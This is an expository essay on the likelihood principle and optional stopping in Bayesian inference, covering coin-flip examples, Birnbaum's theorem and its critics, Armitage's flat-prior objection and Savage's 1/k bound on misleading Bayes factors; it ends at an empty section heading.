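# The likelihood principle and stopping rules in Bayesian inference with improper or mismatched priors

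## Stopping rules, likelihoods and priors

A stopping rule determines when a researcher stops collecting data. It may fix the sample size in advance, or it may depend on the results. For example, a clinical trial may end early because the drug is clearly working, or a psychologist may keep recruiting subjects until the result looks convincing. Statisticians call it optional stopping when a researcher looks at the data so far to decide whether to collect more. Frequentists judge a procedure by how often it would err over many repetitions, and they include the stopping rule in the calculation because it is part of what would be repeated. Bayesians start from a probability distribution over the unknown quantity and update it on the data actually observed. On the standard Bayesian account, the stopping rule does not affect the updated distribution.

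Frequentists worry that testing repeatedly as data arrive produces too many false positives. Colling and Szűcs (2018), in *Statistical reform and the replication crisis*, simulated 10,000 studies of a nonexistent effect, testing each one after ten observations and again after every further observation, up to 1,000. About 46 per cent of the studies reached significance at the 5 per cent level at some point. Bayesians who accept the stopping rule principle reply that the way a study ended makes no difference to what its data show, apart from some unusual rules described below. The principle remains in dispute, and Fletcher (2023), in *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability*, defends the main argument against it. Much of the dispute concerns the Bayesian's prior, and what happens when it is improper (not a real probability distribution) or does not match the world.

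### One record from two designs

Suppose two people want to know whether a coin favours heads. The probability of heads on each flip is θ. The first person decides to flip the coin ten times and gets 7 heads and 3 tails. The second decides to flip until the third tail, which arrives on the tenth flip, so she also gets 7 heads and 3 tails. Wolpert opens his account of the subject in *Statistical Inference* with this example.

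Any particular sequence of 7 heads and 3 tails has probability θ⁷(1−θ)³. The first person fixed the number of flips at ten, which allows 120 such sequences, so the probability of that result is 120θ⁷(1−θ)³. The second person's sequence must end in a tail, and the other two tails can fall anywhere among the first nine flips, which leaves 36 sequences and a probability of 36θ⁷(1−θ)³. Each expression is a likelihood function when read as a function of θ with the data fixed. The two likelihood functions differ only by a constant factor.

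A frequentist test gives the two people different answers. The p-value is the probability, if the hypothesis under test is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For a fair coin and ten flips, that means 7, 8, 9 or 10 heads:

(120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1024 = 176/1024 = 0.172.

For the second design it means seven or more heads before the third tail, which amounts to at most two tails in the first nine flips:

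(1 + 9 + 36) / 512 = 46/512 = 0.090.

At a 10 per cent threshold, the second person rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair and the first does not. They recorded the same data, and their conclusions differ only because of results that neither of them saw, such as twelve heads, which only the second person could have reached.

A Bayesian begins with a prior, a probability distribution for θ before the data. Suppose it is uniform, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood and divides by the total so that the result, called the posterior, integrates to one. The posterior is the distribution for θ after the data. For the first person, the total is 120 times the integral of θ⁷(1−θ)³, or 120/1320, so the factor of 120 in the likelihood cancels. The second person's factor of 36 cancels in the same way. Both therefore have the same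 posterior density, 1320θ⁷(1−θ)³, known as Beta(8,4). Its mean is 2/3, and the probability that θ is one half or less is 0.113. A 95 per cent credible interval, a range that contains θ with posterior probability 0.95, runs from about 0.39 to 0.89.

So is the Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that two hypotheses gave to the data. Take an exactly fair coin against a coin whose θ could be anything, with the uniform prior. Under the first design the fair coin gave the record probability 120/1024 and the alternative gave it 120/1320. Under the second the numerators are both 36. The ratio is 1.29 in favour of the fair coin each time, and multiplying the prior odds by 1.29 gives the posterior odds. (The record leans slightly towards fairness here, although the credible interval sits mostly above one half, because the alternative spreads its probability over many values of θ that fit badly.)

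None of this depended on the prior being uniform. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf (2020), in *Qualitative Robust Bayesianism and the Likelihood Principle*, show for a finite set of candidate values that two results have proportional likelihoods exactly when each prior yields the same posterior from both. Their theorem is about Bayesian updating, while the likelihood principle is the further, contested claim that all the evidence about θ lies in the likelihood function, up to a constant factor.

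### Why the rule cancels

The general argument needs little more than the coin did. Let observations x₁, x₂, … arrive in order, and after each one let the researcher go on with a probability c that may depend on everything seen so far. For most rules c is simply 0 or 1. As Gandenberger (2017), in *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions*, writes it out, the probability of ending with exactly x₁ to xₙ is a chain of alternating factors:

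p(x₁ | θ) · c(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁, θ) · c(x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, θ) · [1 − c(x₁, …, xₙ)]

The c factors depend on the data but not on θ. If C is their product, the probability is C · p(x₁, …, xₙ | θ), which is C times the probability under a fixed sample of size n. In Bayes' theorem, C multiplies both the numerator and the integrand in the denominator, so it comes out of the integral and cancels.

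*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2020) gives a still shorter proof for deterministic stopping rules. If the rule requires stopping after this sequence, then observing the sequence and stopping there is the same event as observing the sequence. Given the sequence, stopping has probability one under every hypothesis, so it cannot favour any of them. The rules under comparison must both be able to produce the data. If the last flip had been a head, for example, someone flipping until the third tail would not have stopped there.

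Rougier (2017), in *Principles for Statistical Inference*, takes an example from the statistician Debabrata Basu in which four stopping rules could have produced the sequence T H T T H H T H H H. The experimenter may have planned ten flips, or flipped until there were six heads, until there were three heads in a row, or until heads led tails by two. The likelihood is θ⁶(1−θ)⁴ in each case. Constants such as 120 and 36 arise only when someone reports the totals without the order.

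The cancellation also holds for stopping rules that look unfair. Gandenberger imagines a drug company scientist who stops as soon as the data favour her drug to a chosen degree, or after 1,000 patients if they never do. Her decision whether to stop after each patient depends on the recorded outcomes alone, so it contributes only c factors. She is more likely than a colleague with a fixed sample to obtain a favourable record from a useless drug, but if both obtain the same record, the posterior is the same. Gandenberger adds that a regulator may still have a Bayesian reason to demand stronger results from her, because a policy of ignoring stopping rules would encourage companies to choose the designs that suit them. That reason concerns the policy's effect on future trials and does not change the probability that this drug works.

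### Rules that carry information of their own

The derivation assumed that the probability of stopping depends on θ only through the data already observed. A stopping rule is noninformative if it meets this condition and informative otherwise. The terms come from Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 book on decision theory. Textbooks often say simply that the rule must not depend on the unknown parameters, as *The Bayesian Way* (2025) does. This shorter version can mislead, because a study's stopping time nearly always depends on θ indirectly. For example, a study that stops at the third tail tends to run longer when the coin has a high θ.

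Berger and Wolpert (1988), in *The Likelihood Principle*, construct a case where the cancellation fails. A coin has θ = 0.49 or θ = 0.51, and the flips arrive at random times, about once a second if θ is 0.49 and about once an hour if it is 0.51. The experimenter stops at the first flip after one minute has passed. Suppose the record shows 60 flips but not their times. Even if 40 of them were heads, the outcomes alone would favour 0.51 by only about 2.2 to 1. The number of flips strongly favours 0.49, because sixty in little over a minute is ordinary at one a second and almost impossible at one an hour. Here the probability of stopping at the sixtieth flip depends on θ, so it stays inside the integral, and an analyst who dropped it would discard nearly all the evidence. If the arrival times are included in the data, the stopping rule depends only on the data and is noninformative again.

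Roberts gave a more practical example in 1967, retold in O'Reilly's *Informative stopping rules*, about estimating the number of fish in a lake. Biologists tag and release a known number, later catch a second sample, and estimate the total from the share of tagged fish in it. If each fish has the same unknown chance of being caught, the size of the second sample also depends on how many fish there are, so it provides information beyond the proportion of tagged fish.

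Berger and Wolpert think informative stopping rules are rare in practice, provided the analyst has included every relevant observation in the data. They trace the disagreement on this point to the mistaken belief that a rule is informative whenever the sample size carries information about θ. The sample size usually does carry some, but a rule is informative only if stopping adds information about θ that is not already in the data.

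Whether the choice of stopping rule adds evidence beyond the data can depend on what the observer already knows. In Gandenberger's story, the regulator may suspect that the scientist ran an unreported pilot study and would have risked a one-sided stopping rule only if the pilot had gone badly. Her choice of rule is then evidence about the drug for him, but not for her, because she already knows how the pilot went.

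### Kinds of prior

The cancellation holds for any prior fixed before the data, but does not determine which prior to use. A flat prior has constant density. For the coin's θ, which lies between 0 and 1, it is the uniform distribution and causes no trouble. For a quantity that can take any real value, such as the difference between two treatments, a constant density integrates to infinity, and a prior with infinite total mass is called improper. Improper priors need not be flat. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) discusses the common prior 1/σ for an unknown standard deviation σ, which falls as σ grows but still has an infinite integral.

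Analysts use improper priors because Bayes' theorem usually turns them into proper posteriors once there are some data. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (Schultzberg and Frånberg, 2026) treats online experiments that compare two versions of a product. With a flat prior on the difference, the posterior is normal, centred on the observed difference, with the usual standard error as its standard deviation. A 95 per cent credible interval therefore has the same endpoints as the ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval for a fixed sample. A Bayes factor, however, needs a proper prior on the quantity under test, because an improper prior has no natural scale. Doubling it leaves the posterior unchanged but doubles the probability of the data under its hypothesis. An improper prior can still be used for a nuisance parameter, an unknown that both hypotheses share but that the study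 is not about, because the arbitrary scale then cancels from the ratio.

The algebra of stopping rules does not fail just because a prior is improper. Hendriksen and colleagues extend their proof to improper priors, provided that a first batch of observations is enough to make the posterior proper. However, an improper prior cannot be interpreted as a source of true parameter values, because nobody can draw a random number from a distribution with infinite mass.

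That matters because the word "prior" can refer to two distributions. The analysis prior is what the analyst puts into Bayes' theorem. The generating prior is the distribution from which the true values come, whether in a computer simulation or across a long series of real studies. When the two differ, the analysis prior is mismatched. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of coins with θ = 0.4 and θ = 0.6, and the analyst, who does not know this, uses the uniform prior. After 7 heads and 3 tails, she puts probability 0.113 on the coin not favouring heads. Among all the coins from the bag that produce this record, the share with θ = 0.4 is 16/97, or 0.165. Both figures are the same under either design, since the same cancellation occurs with the generating prior. The stopping rule therefore does not affect her error on this record, but it does affect how often such records occur and her average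 error over many studies.

In a long-running programme of experiments, the analyst can try to close the gap by estimating the prior from past tests, as Schultzberg and Frånberg describe companies doing. More often, researchers use a default prior, one chosen by convention or formal rule. Psychologists often use a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, for the size of an effect in standard deviations. De Heide and Grünwald apply this prior to a new fertiliser for corn that normally grows two metres high. If the standard deviation is one metre, the prior gives a probability of just over one in twenty that the fertiliser adds six metres or more.

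Whether that is an objection depends on what one takes a prior to be. For subjective Bayesians, following Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, it is a person's own degree of belief, and holding it means being willing to bet at the odds it sets, so nobody who doubts the six-metre fertiliser should use that Cauchy curve. Objective Bayesians, following Harold Jeffreys, want a prior that any rational person with little information could adopt, and they derive it from formal rules. Some of these rules depend on the sampling design, so the two coin-flippers can start from different priors and end with different posteriors. Pragmatic Bayesians, whom de Heide and Grünwald describe as the largest group among statisticians today, choose priors using a mix of knowledge, convention and ease of computation. Since they admit that parts of the prior are arbitrary, they check how the results change under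 another prior or under a fixed true value. A subjective Bayesian can judge a stopping rule by averaging over her own prior, because that average is what she expects to happen. Someone who never believed the prior has no such reason to trust the average, and will want to know how the method performs when the true value is not drawn from that prior.

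## The claim that stopping rules do not matter, 1947–1963

George Barnard, a British statistician, argued in 1947 that the stopping rule does not affect the evidence in the data. He made the claim in a review of Abraham Wald's *Sequential Analysis*, a book on tests that examine the data as they arrive, and in a short paper on significance levels. His first argument was that a sequential experiment's design is whatever the experimenter intended to do, and people judging the results cannot observe those intentions. In 1949 he developed a wider theory of inference from likelihoods.

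Leonard Savage, an American statistician, heard from Barnard in the summer of 1952 that stopping rules do not matter, and thought the claim a scandal. Seven years later he defended it in a lecture at Birkbeck College, London, saying that he had once found the idea "patently wrong" and could now scarcely believe that anyone resisted it. *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962) contains the lecture and the discussion that followed. The philosopher Deborah Mayo objects in *Barnard's Birthday* (2013), a post on her blog Error Statistics, that Savage never answered the concerns behind his first reaction.

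When Savage wrote his 1954 book on subjective probability, he expected the theory to provide a better justification for the statistics that people already practised. By 1959 he thought it required them to abandon or seriously modify significance levels, confidence levels and unbiased estimates. He had never been comfortable with Barnard's argument from intentions, and he based his own case on Bayes' theorem.

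### The principle at the 1959 forum

Savage gave the example of a researcher who examines 100 flies and finds 6 with red eyes. The researcher may have planned to examine 100 flies, or to continue until he had found 6 with red eyes. If θ is the share of red-eyed flies in the population, the probability of the result is proportional to θ⁶(1−θ)⁹⁴ under both plans. The result is therefore about 357 times as probable if the share is 6 per cent as if it is 1 per cent, under either plan. The unbiased estimate of θ, which is right on average over repeated studies, does depend on the plan. In the discussion, Maurice Bartlett gave this estimate as 6/100 for the fixed sample and 5/99 for the other plan, though he agreed with Savage that unbiasedness is unimportant.

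Now suppose the researcher admits that he stopped at 100 because he felt he had enough data to overthrow a popular theory that about 1 per cent of flies have red eyes. Savage held that 6 red-eyed flies in 100 are still the same evidence. He knew that a persistent experimenter can eventually reject a true hypothesis at any significance level. He concluded that the significance level is a poor measure of how much data show, whereas other statisticians concluded that such an experimenter's data are worthless or need special treatment.

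He called the general rule the likelihood principle. It concerns two experiments on the same unknown θ, one with result x and the other with result y. If

p₁(x | θ) = k · p₂(y | θ) for every θ,

where k is positive and does not depend on θ, then x and y are the same evidence about θ.

The stopping rule principle is narrower than the likelihood principle. As *Stopping rules as experimental design* (Fletcher, 2019) states it, the same data from a sequential experiment should yield the same evidence, whichever stopping rule the experimenter used. The principle has to be restricted to noninformative stopping rules.

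The likelihood principle entails the stopping rule principle, because any two noninformative rules that could have produced the data give proportional likelihoods. The converse is false, because the likelihood principle also covers experiments that differ in other ways. Savage gave the example of a clinic that wants to estimate the chance that children survive five years after the onset of a serious disease. Children arrive at different times after onset, and some parents withdraw them early. Savage divided the five years into short intervals and showed that only two counts per interval matter: how many children were alive and under observation at the start, and how many of them survived it. The process by which children entered and left contributes a factor that cancels, provided it is unrelated to their prognosis. Savage suspected that the two are often related in practice. Someone could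 accept the stopping rule principle and still reject this argument.

By 1959, after a long correspondence with Bartlett, Barnard had narrowed his claim. He still thought the stopping rule irrelevant when a researcher chooses among specified hypotheses, but he now thought it relevant when the researcher asks only whether the data fit a single hypothesis and has not yet specified any alternative. His example was someone who sets out to demonstrate extrasensory perception and keeps testing until the result is significant at the one in ten thousand level. Barnard would then consider how long it took, and he would regard success after a very long run as very weak evidence. Savage replied that the alternatives are clear enough in this case, because scores should be slightly above chance if extrasensory perception exists. Barnard's more general point was harder to answer. According to Savage and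 colleagues, he denied that anyone can list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data, but the probabilities of hypotheses add up to one only over a complete list.

Gelman (2014) makes a similar division, writing that a stopping rule can matter to a Bayesian both in drawing inferences from a model and in checking it. In an earlier comment on Error Statistics' *Who is allowed to cheat?*, he had explained that the likelihood principle holds for inference within a model but not for checking the model. A check compares the data with what the model would have produced in other runs of the study, and those runs depend on when the researcher would have stopped. He added that stopping in response to the data also affects how much an inference depends on the model's assumptions.

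Edwards, Lindman and Savage presented the principle to psychologists in 1963, in *Bayesian Statistical Inference for Psychological Research*. They thought it entirely appropriate to collect data until a point is proved or disproved, or "until the data collector runs out of time, money, or patience". In a passage that Error Statistics quotes, they applied this to data of any kind and to any stopping criterion that is sure to be met eventually. That includes sampling until a result looks significant. Frequentists find this rule the most objectionable, and Peter Armitage had already raised it against Savage at the forum.

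### Birnbaum's theorem

Savage's derivation relied on a prior, so it could not persuade anyone who refused to use one. In 1962 Allan Birnbaum, another American statistician, published a derivation that needed no prior. He wrote Ev(E, x) for the evidential meaning of result x in experiment E, and began with two principles that many frequentists found acceptable.

A summary of data is sufficient if, once it is known, the probabilities of the remaining details do not depend on θ. In ten flips of a coin, the number of heads is sufficient because all sequences with the same number of heads are equally likely, whatever θ is. Under the sufficiency principle, two results with the same value of a sufficient summary are the same evidence about θ.

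The conditionality principle concerns experiments chosen at random. Suppose a laboratory tosses a coin to decide whether to weigh a sample on a precise scale or a crude one. If the coin selects the precise scale, the evidence is the same as if the laboratory had never considered the crude one.

Birnbaum's proof joins two experiments into a mixture. In experiment E₁, the first coin-flipper from the earlier example flips ten times, and in E₂ the second flips until the third tail. Both get 7 heads and 3 tails. In the mixture, E*, the toss of a separate, fair coin determines whether E₁ or E₂ is run.

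1. In E*, the result "E₁ was run and gave 7 heads and 3 tails" has probability 60θ⁷(1−θ)³, half of what it has in E₁ alone. The matching result for E₂ has probability 18θ⁷(1−θ)³. Given that one of the two occurred, the chance that it was the first is 60/78 for every θ. A summary that merges these two results and keeps all others separate is therefore sufficient, and by the sufficiency principle the two results are the same evidence.
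2. By conditionality, the first of these results is the same evidence as 7 heads and 3 tails in E₁ alone.
3. By conditionality again, the second is the same evidence as 7 heads and 3 tails in E₂ alone.
4. The two coin-flippers therefore have the same evidence about θ.

The proof works for any two results with proportional likelihoods, not just coin tosses, because the ratio in the first step is then the same for every θ. Anyone who accepts both principles must therefore accept the likelihood principle. The likelihood principle also implies both of them.

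Birnbaum later became dissatisfied with this conclusion. By 1969 he was writing, in a passage that Error Statistics quotes, that the likelihood concept does not allow useful appraisal or control of the probabilities of error.

### Objections to the theorem

The p-values for the coin, 0.172 for the ten flips and 0.090 for the flips until the third tail, show where a frequentist can object. In the mixture, a frequentist who merges the two results, as the first step allows, averages over both designs and reports 0.131 in either case. One who considers only the experiment that took place reports 0.172 or 0.090. A frequentist cannot report both the average and the separate figures as the strength of the same evidence.

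Mayo built an objection on this conflict in 2014. *Strong Likelihood Principle* (Vos, 2026) recounts that she used the statistician David Cox's version of conditionality and constructed frequentist cases that satisfy it and sufficiency but violate the likelihood principle. Philip Dawid replied that Cox's principle is not Birnbaum's. Cox's is an instruction to analyse the experiment actually performed, whereas Birnbaum's treats the result in the mixture and the result in the single experiment as equivalent evidence, so either can replace the other. Dawid was right that the theorem holds for Birnbaum's principle, but his reply does not compel frequentists to accept the likelihood principle, because they can follow Cox's instruction without accepting the equivalence.

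Michael Evans had raised a different difficulty in 2013. He treated each principle as a set of pairs of results that count as equal evidence. Sufficiency and conditionality do not directly link every pair with proportional likelihoods, and the remaining pairs can be linked only through chains of other results. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026), in *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*, give an example with two possible parameter values, θ₁ and θ₂. In one experiment, result x has probability 0.1 under θ₁ and 0.2 under θ₂. In another, result u has probabilities 0.2 and 0.4. The likelihoods are proportional, but neither principle links x and u directly, and their p-values against θ₁ are 0.1 and 0.2.

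A short calculation shows how a chain can connect them. Toss a fair coin. On heads, run the first experiment. On tails, run an invented experiment in which a result z has probability 0.4 under θ₁ and 0.3 under θ₂. The event "heads and x, or tails and z" then has these probabilities:

under θ₁: 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25

under θ₂: 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25

This event has probability 0.25 under both θ₁ and θ₂, so a broad version of conditionality allows the analyst to condition on it, as on the coin toss. Given the event, x has probability 0.05/0.25 = 0.2 under θ₁ and 0.10/0.25 = 0.4 under θ₂, the same probabilities as u. Conditioning in two different ways has turned the first result into the second without using sufficiency. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota prove that, for finite models, conditionality alone always generates the likelihood principle this way, and that a chain of four links is enough.

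Conditioning on the coin toss is more convincing than conditioning on the event "heads and x, or tails and z", because the toss is a real stage of the experiment and nobody would think of the other event as one. John Kalbfleisch drew this distinction in 1975 and proposed a conditionality principle limited to real stages. That limit alone does not invalidate Birnbaum's original proof, which conditions only on the coin toss and relies on sufficiency for the rest.

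Others have defended the theorem. Gandenberger published a new proof in 2015, designed to avoid earlier ways of blocking Birnbaum's, and Víctor Peña and James Berger argued in 2017, against Evans and Mayo, that the original proof is correct. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota have verified the relations between the principles in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. For finite models, the methods that respect Birnbaum's conditionality are exactly those that respect the likelihood principle. A standard p-value based on likelihood ratios respects sufficiency but not conditionality, so a frequentist who wants to keep that p-value must reject conditionality as an equivalence. A frequentist can reject it because, if evidence includes how often a method would err, a result in a mixture of experiments and the same result in a single experiment need not be equal evidence.

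Vos disputes the proof's conclusion rather than its steps. He defines the likelihood as a function on a family of probability distributions, instead of on the values of θ that label them. Flipping ten times and flipping until the third tail involve different families, so on this definition their likelihoods cannot be proportional, and the principle applies only within a single family. He compares the usual version to a law that treats fifty Canadian dollars as equal to fifty US dollars because the numbers match. The comparison is weak for the coin, because θ is the coin's chance of heads under both designs. Birnbaum's mixture also places both designs in one family, where Vos's restricted principle already treats the two results as equivalent, and conditionality supplies the remaining steps of the proof.

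### Why a Bayesian does not need the theorem

Bayesians can avoid this dispute because Bayes' theorem gives the same posterior for two results with proportional likelihoods. This argument does not use sufficiency, conditionality or mixtures.

This works only if the prior is the same for both experiments. A subjective Bayesian has no reason to change an opinion about the coin because of a plan to stop at the third tail, unless the plan reveals something about the coin. An objective Bayesian whose formal rule assigns different priors to the two coin-flippers' experiments still applies Bayes' theorem but no longer follows the likelihood principle.

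The design can also influence the prior because people use approximate priors. At the forum, the statistician I. J. Good remarked that a prior that seems reasonable for a moderate-sized experiment may be a bad choice for a very large one. He said that people simplify their priors because they know in advance that they will not run more than, say, a million trials.

Savage himself treated flat priors as approximations of this kind. He imagined weighing a potato on a balance whose errors have a standard deviation of one gram, and getting a reading of 174.3 grams. Before the weighing, the owner has only vague opinions about the weight. If those opinions hardly vary within about five grams of the reading, and do not strongly favour some weight further away, the posterior is close to the one a flat prior gives, a normal distribution centred on 174.3 grams with a standard deviation of one gram.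 But Savage rejected Harold Jeffreys's view that someone who knows nothing about the potato should use a literally flat prior, since such a prior "does not really represent the initial opinion of anybody". His approximation is good only when the data are precise compared with the prior opinion. Under an open-ended stopping rule, the researcher does not know in advance how precise the data will be, and so cannot be sure that a flat prior will be a good approximation.

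### Two researchers with the same data

*Beautiful Probability* (Yudkowsky 2008) restates the principle for general readers, using an example from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Two medical researchers test the same treatment in different hospitals. One decides beforehand to treat 100 patients. The other has staked his reputation on the treatment and will continue until the data indicate a cure rate definitely above 60 per cent. Both stop after 100 patients with 70 cures, and neither would falsify data. Yudkowsky argues that their results have the same evidential force. Either record is about 8.7 times as probable if the true cure rate is 70 per cent as it is if the rate is 60 per cent.

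Yudkowsky's first reason is that the force of an experiment should not depend on a researcher's private thoughts, which is close to the argument Barnard gave Savage in 1952. Mayo answers that a stopping plan changes a test's real chance of error, no matter who knows about the plan. Yudkowsky's second reason is stronger, because given the true cure rate, the researcher's intentions do not affect how likely these patients were to recover. That is enough for a Bayesian, but a frequentist can agree with it and still deny that the probability of the observed data is all that matters.

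A Bayesian can still object that the choice of plan may be evidence about what the researcher already knew. If an outsider learns both the plan and the data, Bayes' theorem gives

p(θ | plan, data) ∝ p(θ) · p(plan | θ) · p(data | plan, θ).

Yudkowsky's argument concerns the last factor. The middle factor has no effect if the researcher's choice of plan was unrelated to the cure rate, but he may have chosen it after seeing how earlier patients fared. Suppose he would choose the open-ended plan with probability 0.6 if the cure rate were 60 per cent, because the early results would make him doubtful, and with probability 0.3 if it were 70 per cent. The choice then favours the lower rate by 2 to 1 and reduces the outsider's 8.7 to about 4.3. It could instead favour the higher rate, if staking a reputation on the treatment is a sign of well-founded confidence. This is the regulator's position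 in Gandenberger's drug story. It is consistent with the stopping rule principle, which concerns what the data add once the plan is known, but an outsider who ignores the plan may miss evidence.

In a comment below *Beautiful Probability*, a reader raises a different worry, that twenty researchers may have adopted the open-ended plan and nineteen are still treating patients because they never reached 60 per cent. If there was only one researcher, the possibility that he might never have published doesn't affect the inference, because the probability that he would stop with this record and publish it equals the probability of the record. If there were twenty, the nineteen missing reports are also evidence, and they are much more likely if the treatment seldom works. To allow for them, a reader would need to know how many studies began.

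## Armitage's flat-prior objection and the first replies, 1959–1970

At the 1959 forum, Peter Armitage, a British medical statistician, accepted Savage's algebra showing that posterior probabilities do not depend on the stopping rule, but unlike Savage, he considered this a flaw. If a man deliberately stops once his data have moved far enough from a hypothesis, Armitage said, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that". As Savage and colleagues record, he asked whether Savage's persistent experimenter, who can reach any significance level, could also push the null value as far as he liked into the tail of a Bayesian's posterior distribution.

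I. J. Good had been raising the mathematics behind this question with other statisticians since 1950. In a passage that Error Statistics quotes, he joked that a follower of R. A. Fisher, the founder of significance testing, can cheat by pretending to have a plane to catch, like a gambler who leaves the table while ahead, but a Bayesian cannot. Years later, Mayo told him she drew the opposite lesson, that Bayesians are the ones allowed to cheat, because frequentists have to report how the stopping rule changed their error rates. Armitage's example is the strongest support for her view.

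### Sampling until the interval excludes zero

Each observation comes from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and standard deviation one, written N(θ,1). The analyst uses a flat prior for θ. After n observations with average x̄, her posterior is normal with mean x̄ and standard deviation 1/√n, and her 95 per cent credible interval is

x̄ ± 1.96/√n.

The experimenter wants the analyst to believe that θ is not zero, so he keeps sampling until this interval excludes zero. That happens as soon as z, the distance of x̄ from zero in standard errors, exceeds 1.96. Suppose he stops at the fiftieth observation, with an average of 0.28. The interval runs from 0.003 to 0.557, and the posterior probability that θ is positive is 0.976. His stopping rule is noninformative, so the analyst reports the same results as she would have for a planned sample of fifty.

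If θ is not zero, z grows roughly in proportion to √n and must pass 1.96 eventually. If θ is exactly zero, the answer comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far a running sum of random terms strays from its expected value. In this example it implies that, however large n becomes, z keeps coming back close to

√(2 ln ln n).

This quantity has no upper limit, so z passes 1.96 with probability one, and would also pass 3 or 10. But the quantity grows extremely slowly, reaching 1.96 at about 920 observations and 3 at about 10³⁹, although in many runs z passes those values much sooner.

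When θ is zero, the experimenter is certain to stop with an interval that misses the true value, so the interval's coverage there is zero. By continuity, its coverage is close to zero when θ is very near zero. Berger and Wolpert, who defend the stopping rule principle, grant that the experimenter has made the analyst perceive a nonzero θ "and has done so honestly", but they warn that the rule is risky for him because he may have to take an enormous sample. The average sample size is infinite when θ is zero. Abraham Wald proved that a finite average sample size must equal the average square of the observations' sum at stopping. Under this rule that square is always more than 1.96², or 3.84, times the sample size, so the two averages cannot be equal.

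### How quickly the risk grows

The result is certain only in the limit, and it would matter little if the risk stayed small in studies of realistic length. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, asked whether the risk becomes noticeable only after a very large number of tests. They calculated it for binomial, normal and exponential observations. Statistics in Seattle's blog post *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) reproduces their binomial table by simulation, with 10,000 runs for each entry. Each run simulates an experimenter who tests a fair coin after every flip, up to some maximum.

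| Maximum number of flips | Ever significant at the 1% level | Ever significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 6% |
| 20 | 2% | 10% |
| 50 | 4% | 17% |
| 100 | 6% | 23% |
| 150 | 7% | 26% |

No result from five or fewer coin flips can reach the 5 per cent level, but normal observations have no such limit. When they are tested repeatedly at that level, the 1969 figures for the risk of a false positive are 8 per cent after two tests, 14 after five, 19 after ten, 25 after twenty and 32 after fifty. The risk rises fastest at the beginning, and most of the risk in a study of fifty observations comes from the first ten tests.

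The flat-prior interval excludes zero exactly when the ordinary two-sided test is significant, so the figures for the normal case are also the rates at which Armitage's Bayesian wrongly excludes a true value of zero.

Frequentists can correct for repeated looks at the data by using a stricter significance threshold at each one. Klim McPherson showed in 1974 that a threshold of 1.07 per cent at each of ten looks keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5 per cent, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*. A Bayesian who accepts the stopping rule principle cannot widen her interval merely because the experimenter looked ten times. If her answer is wrong, she has to find the fault in the model or the prior.

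### Savage's reply and the 1/k bound

Savage answered Armitage's question with "surely no, under any interpretation". He said that nobody can be sure that continued sampling will eventually produce data that justify an unjustifiable conclusion, just as nobody can build a perpetual-motion machine.

He began with an urn that holds either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. An experimenter who wants to show that the urn is mostly red draws balls with replacement until the data favour his hypothesis by at least 10 to 1. Each red ball multiplies the likelihood ratio by 3 and each black ball divides it by 3, so he needs three more red balls than black, which gives a ratio of 27. If the urn is in fact mostly black, the chance that red ever gets one ball ahead is 1/3, and the chance that it ever gets three ahead is (1/3)³, or 1/27. The experimenter therefore fails with probability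 26/27, even with unlimited draws.

The same limit applies whenever the null hypothesis is a single value and the prior on the alternative is proper. Let f₀ be the probability density of the data under the null, and let m be their density under the alternative, averaged over its prior. The Bayes factor against the null is m/f₀. Let Aₙ be the set of records in which this factor first reaches k at observation n. On every record in Aₙ, f₀ is at most m/k. Adding up over the set gives

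P₀(Aₙ) ≤ (1/k) · M(Aₙ),

where P₀ and M are the probabilities under the null and under the alternative. The factor can reach k for the first time only once, so the sets for different n do not overlap, and summing over all n gives

P₀(the factor ever reaches k) ≤ (1/k) · M(the factor ever reaches k) ≤ 1/k.

The last inequality holds because M is a probability and cannot exceed one. A flat prior on the alternative breaks the proof at this step, since the total mass under M is then infinite. (Other authors later extended the bound to more general hypotheses and priors.)

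Edwards, Lindman and Savage told psychologists in 1963 that if you set out to collect data until the posterior probability of a true hypothesis falls to 0.01, then 99 times out of 100 you will never manage it, and neither will your children. Their figure assumes roughly even prior odds, so the Bayes factor against the hypothesis must reach 99, which happens with probability at most 1/99. If someone initially gave the true hypothesis a 10 per cent chance, the factor only has to reach 11, and the bound rises to 1/11.

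The law of the iterated logarithm still applies, but it no longer helps the experimenter. If the alternative gives θ a N(0,1) prior, he needs a z of about 2.8 at ten observations, 3.1 at a hundred and 3.7 at ten thousand to reach a Bayes factor of 10. The required z grows roughly like √(ln n), faster than the √(2 ln ln n) bound that the law places on fluctuations in z, so a run that has not succeeded early will probably never succeed.

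The prior on the alternative has to be set before the data are seen. If a coin is fair and the rival hypothesis, fixed in advance, is that heads comes up 55 per cent of the time, the chance of ever reaching 20 to 1 in favour of the rival is between 4.5 and 5 per cent. But an experimenter who chooses the rival after seeing the flips can wait for z to pass 2.45, which is certain to happen, and then propose whatever bias fits best. With 5,123 heads in 10,000 flips, for example, a bias of 51.23 per cent beats the fair coin by about 21 to 1, while the fair coin beats the 55 per cent rival by more than 100 billion to 1. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over all biases would favour the fair coin by about 4 to 1, because the few biases that beat it have little prior probability.

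Mayo has compared searching for the best-fitting alternative with optional stopping, and the comparison is fair in that the maximum likelihood ratio does not protect against either. A Bayesian is safer only because she averages over the alternatives instead of picking the best-fitting one.

### Cornfield's lump of prior probability

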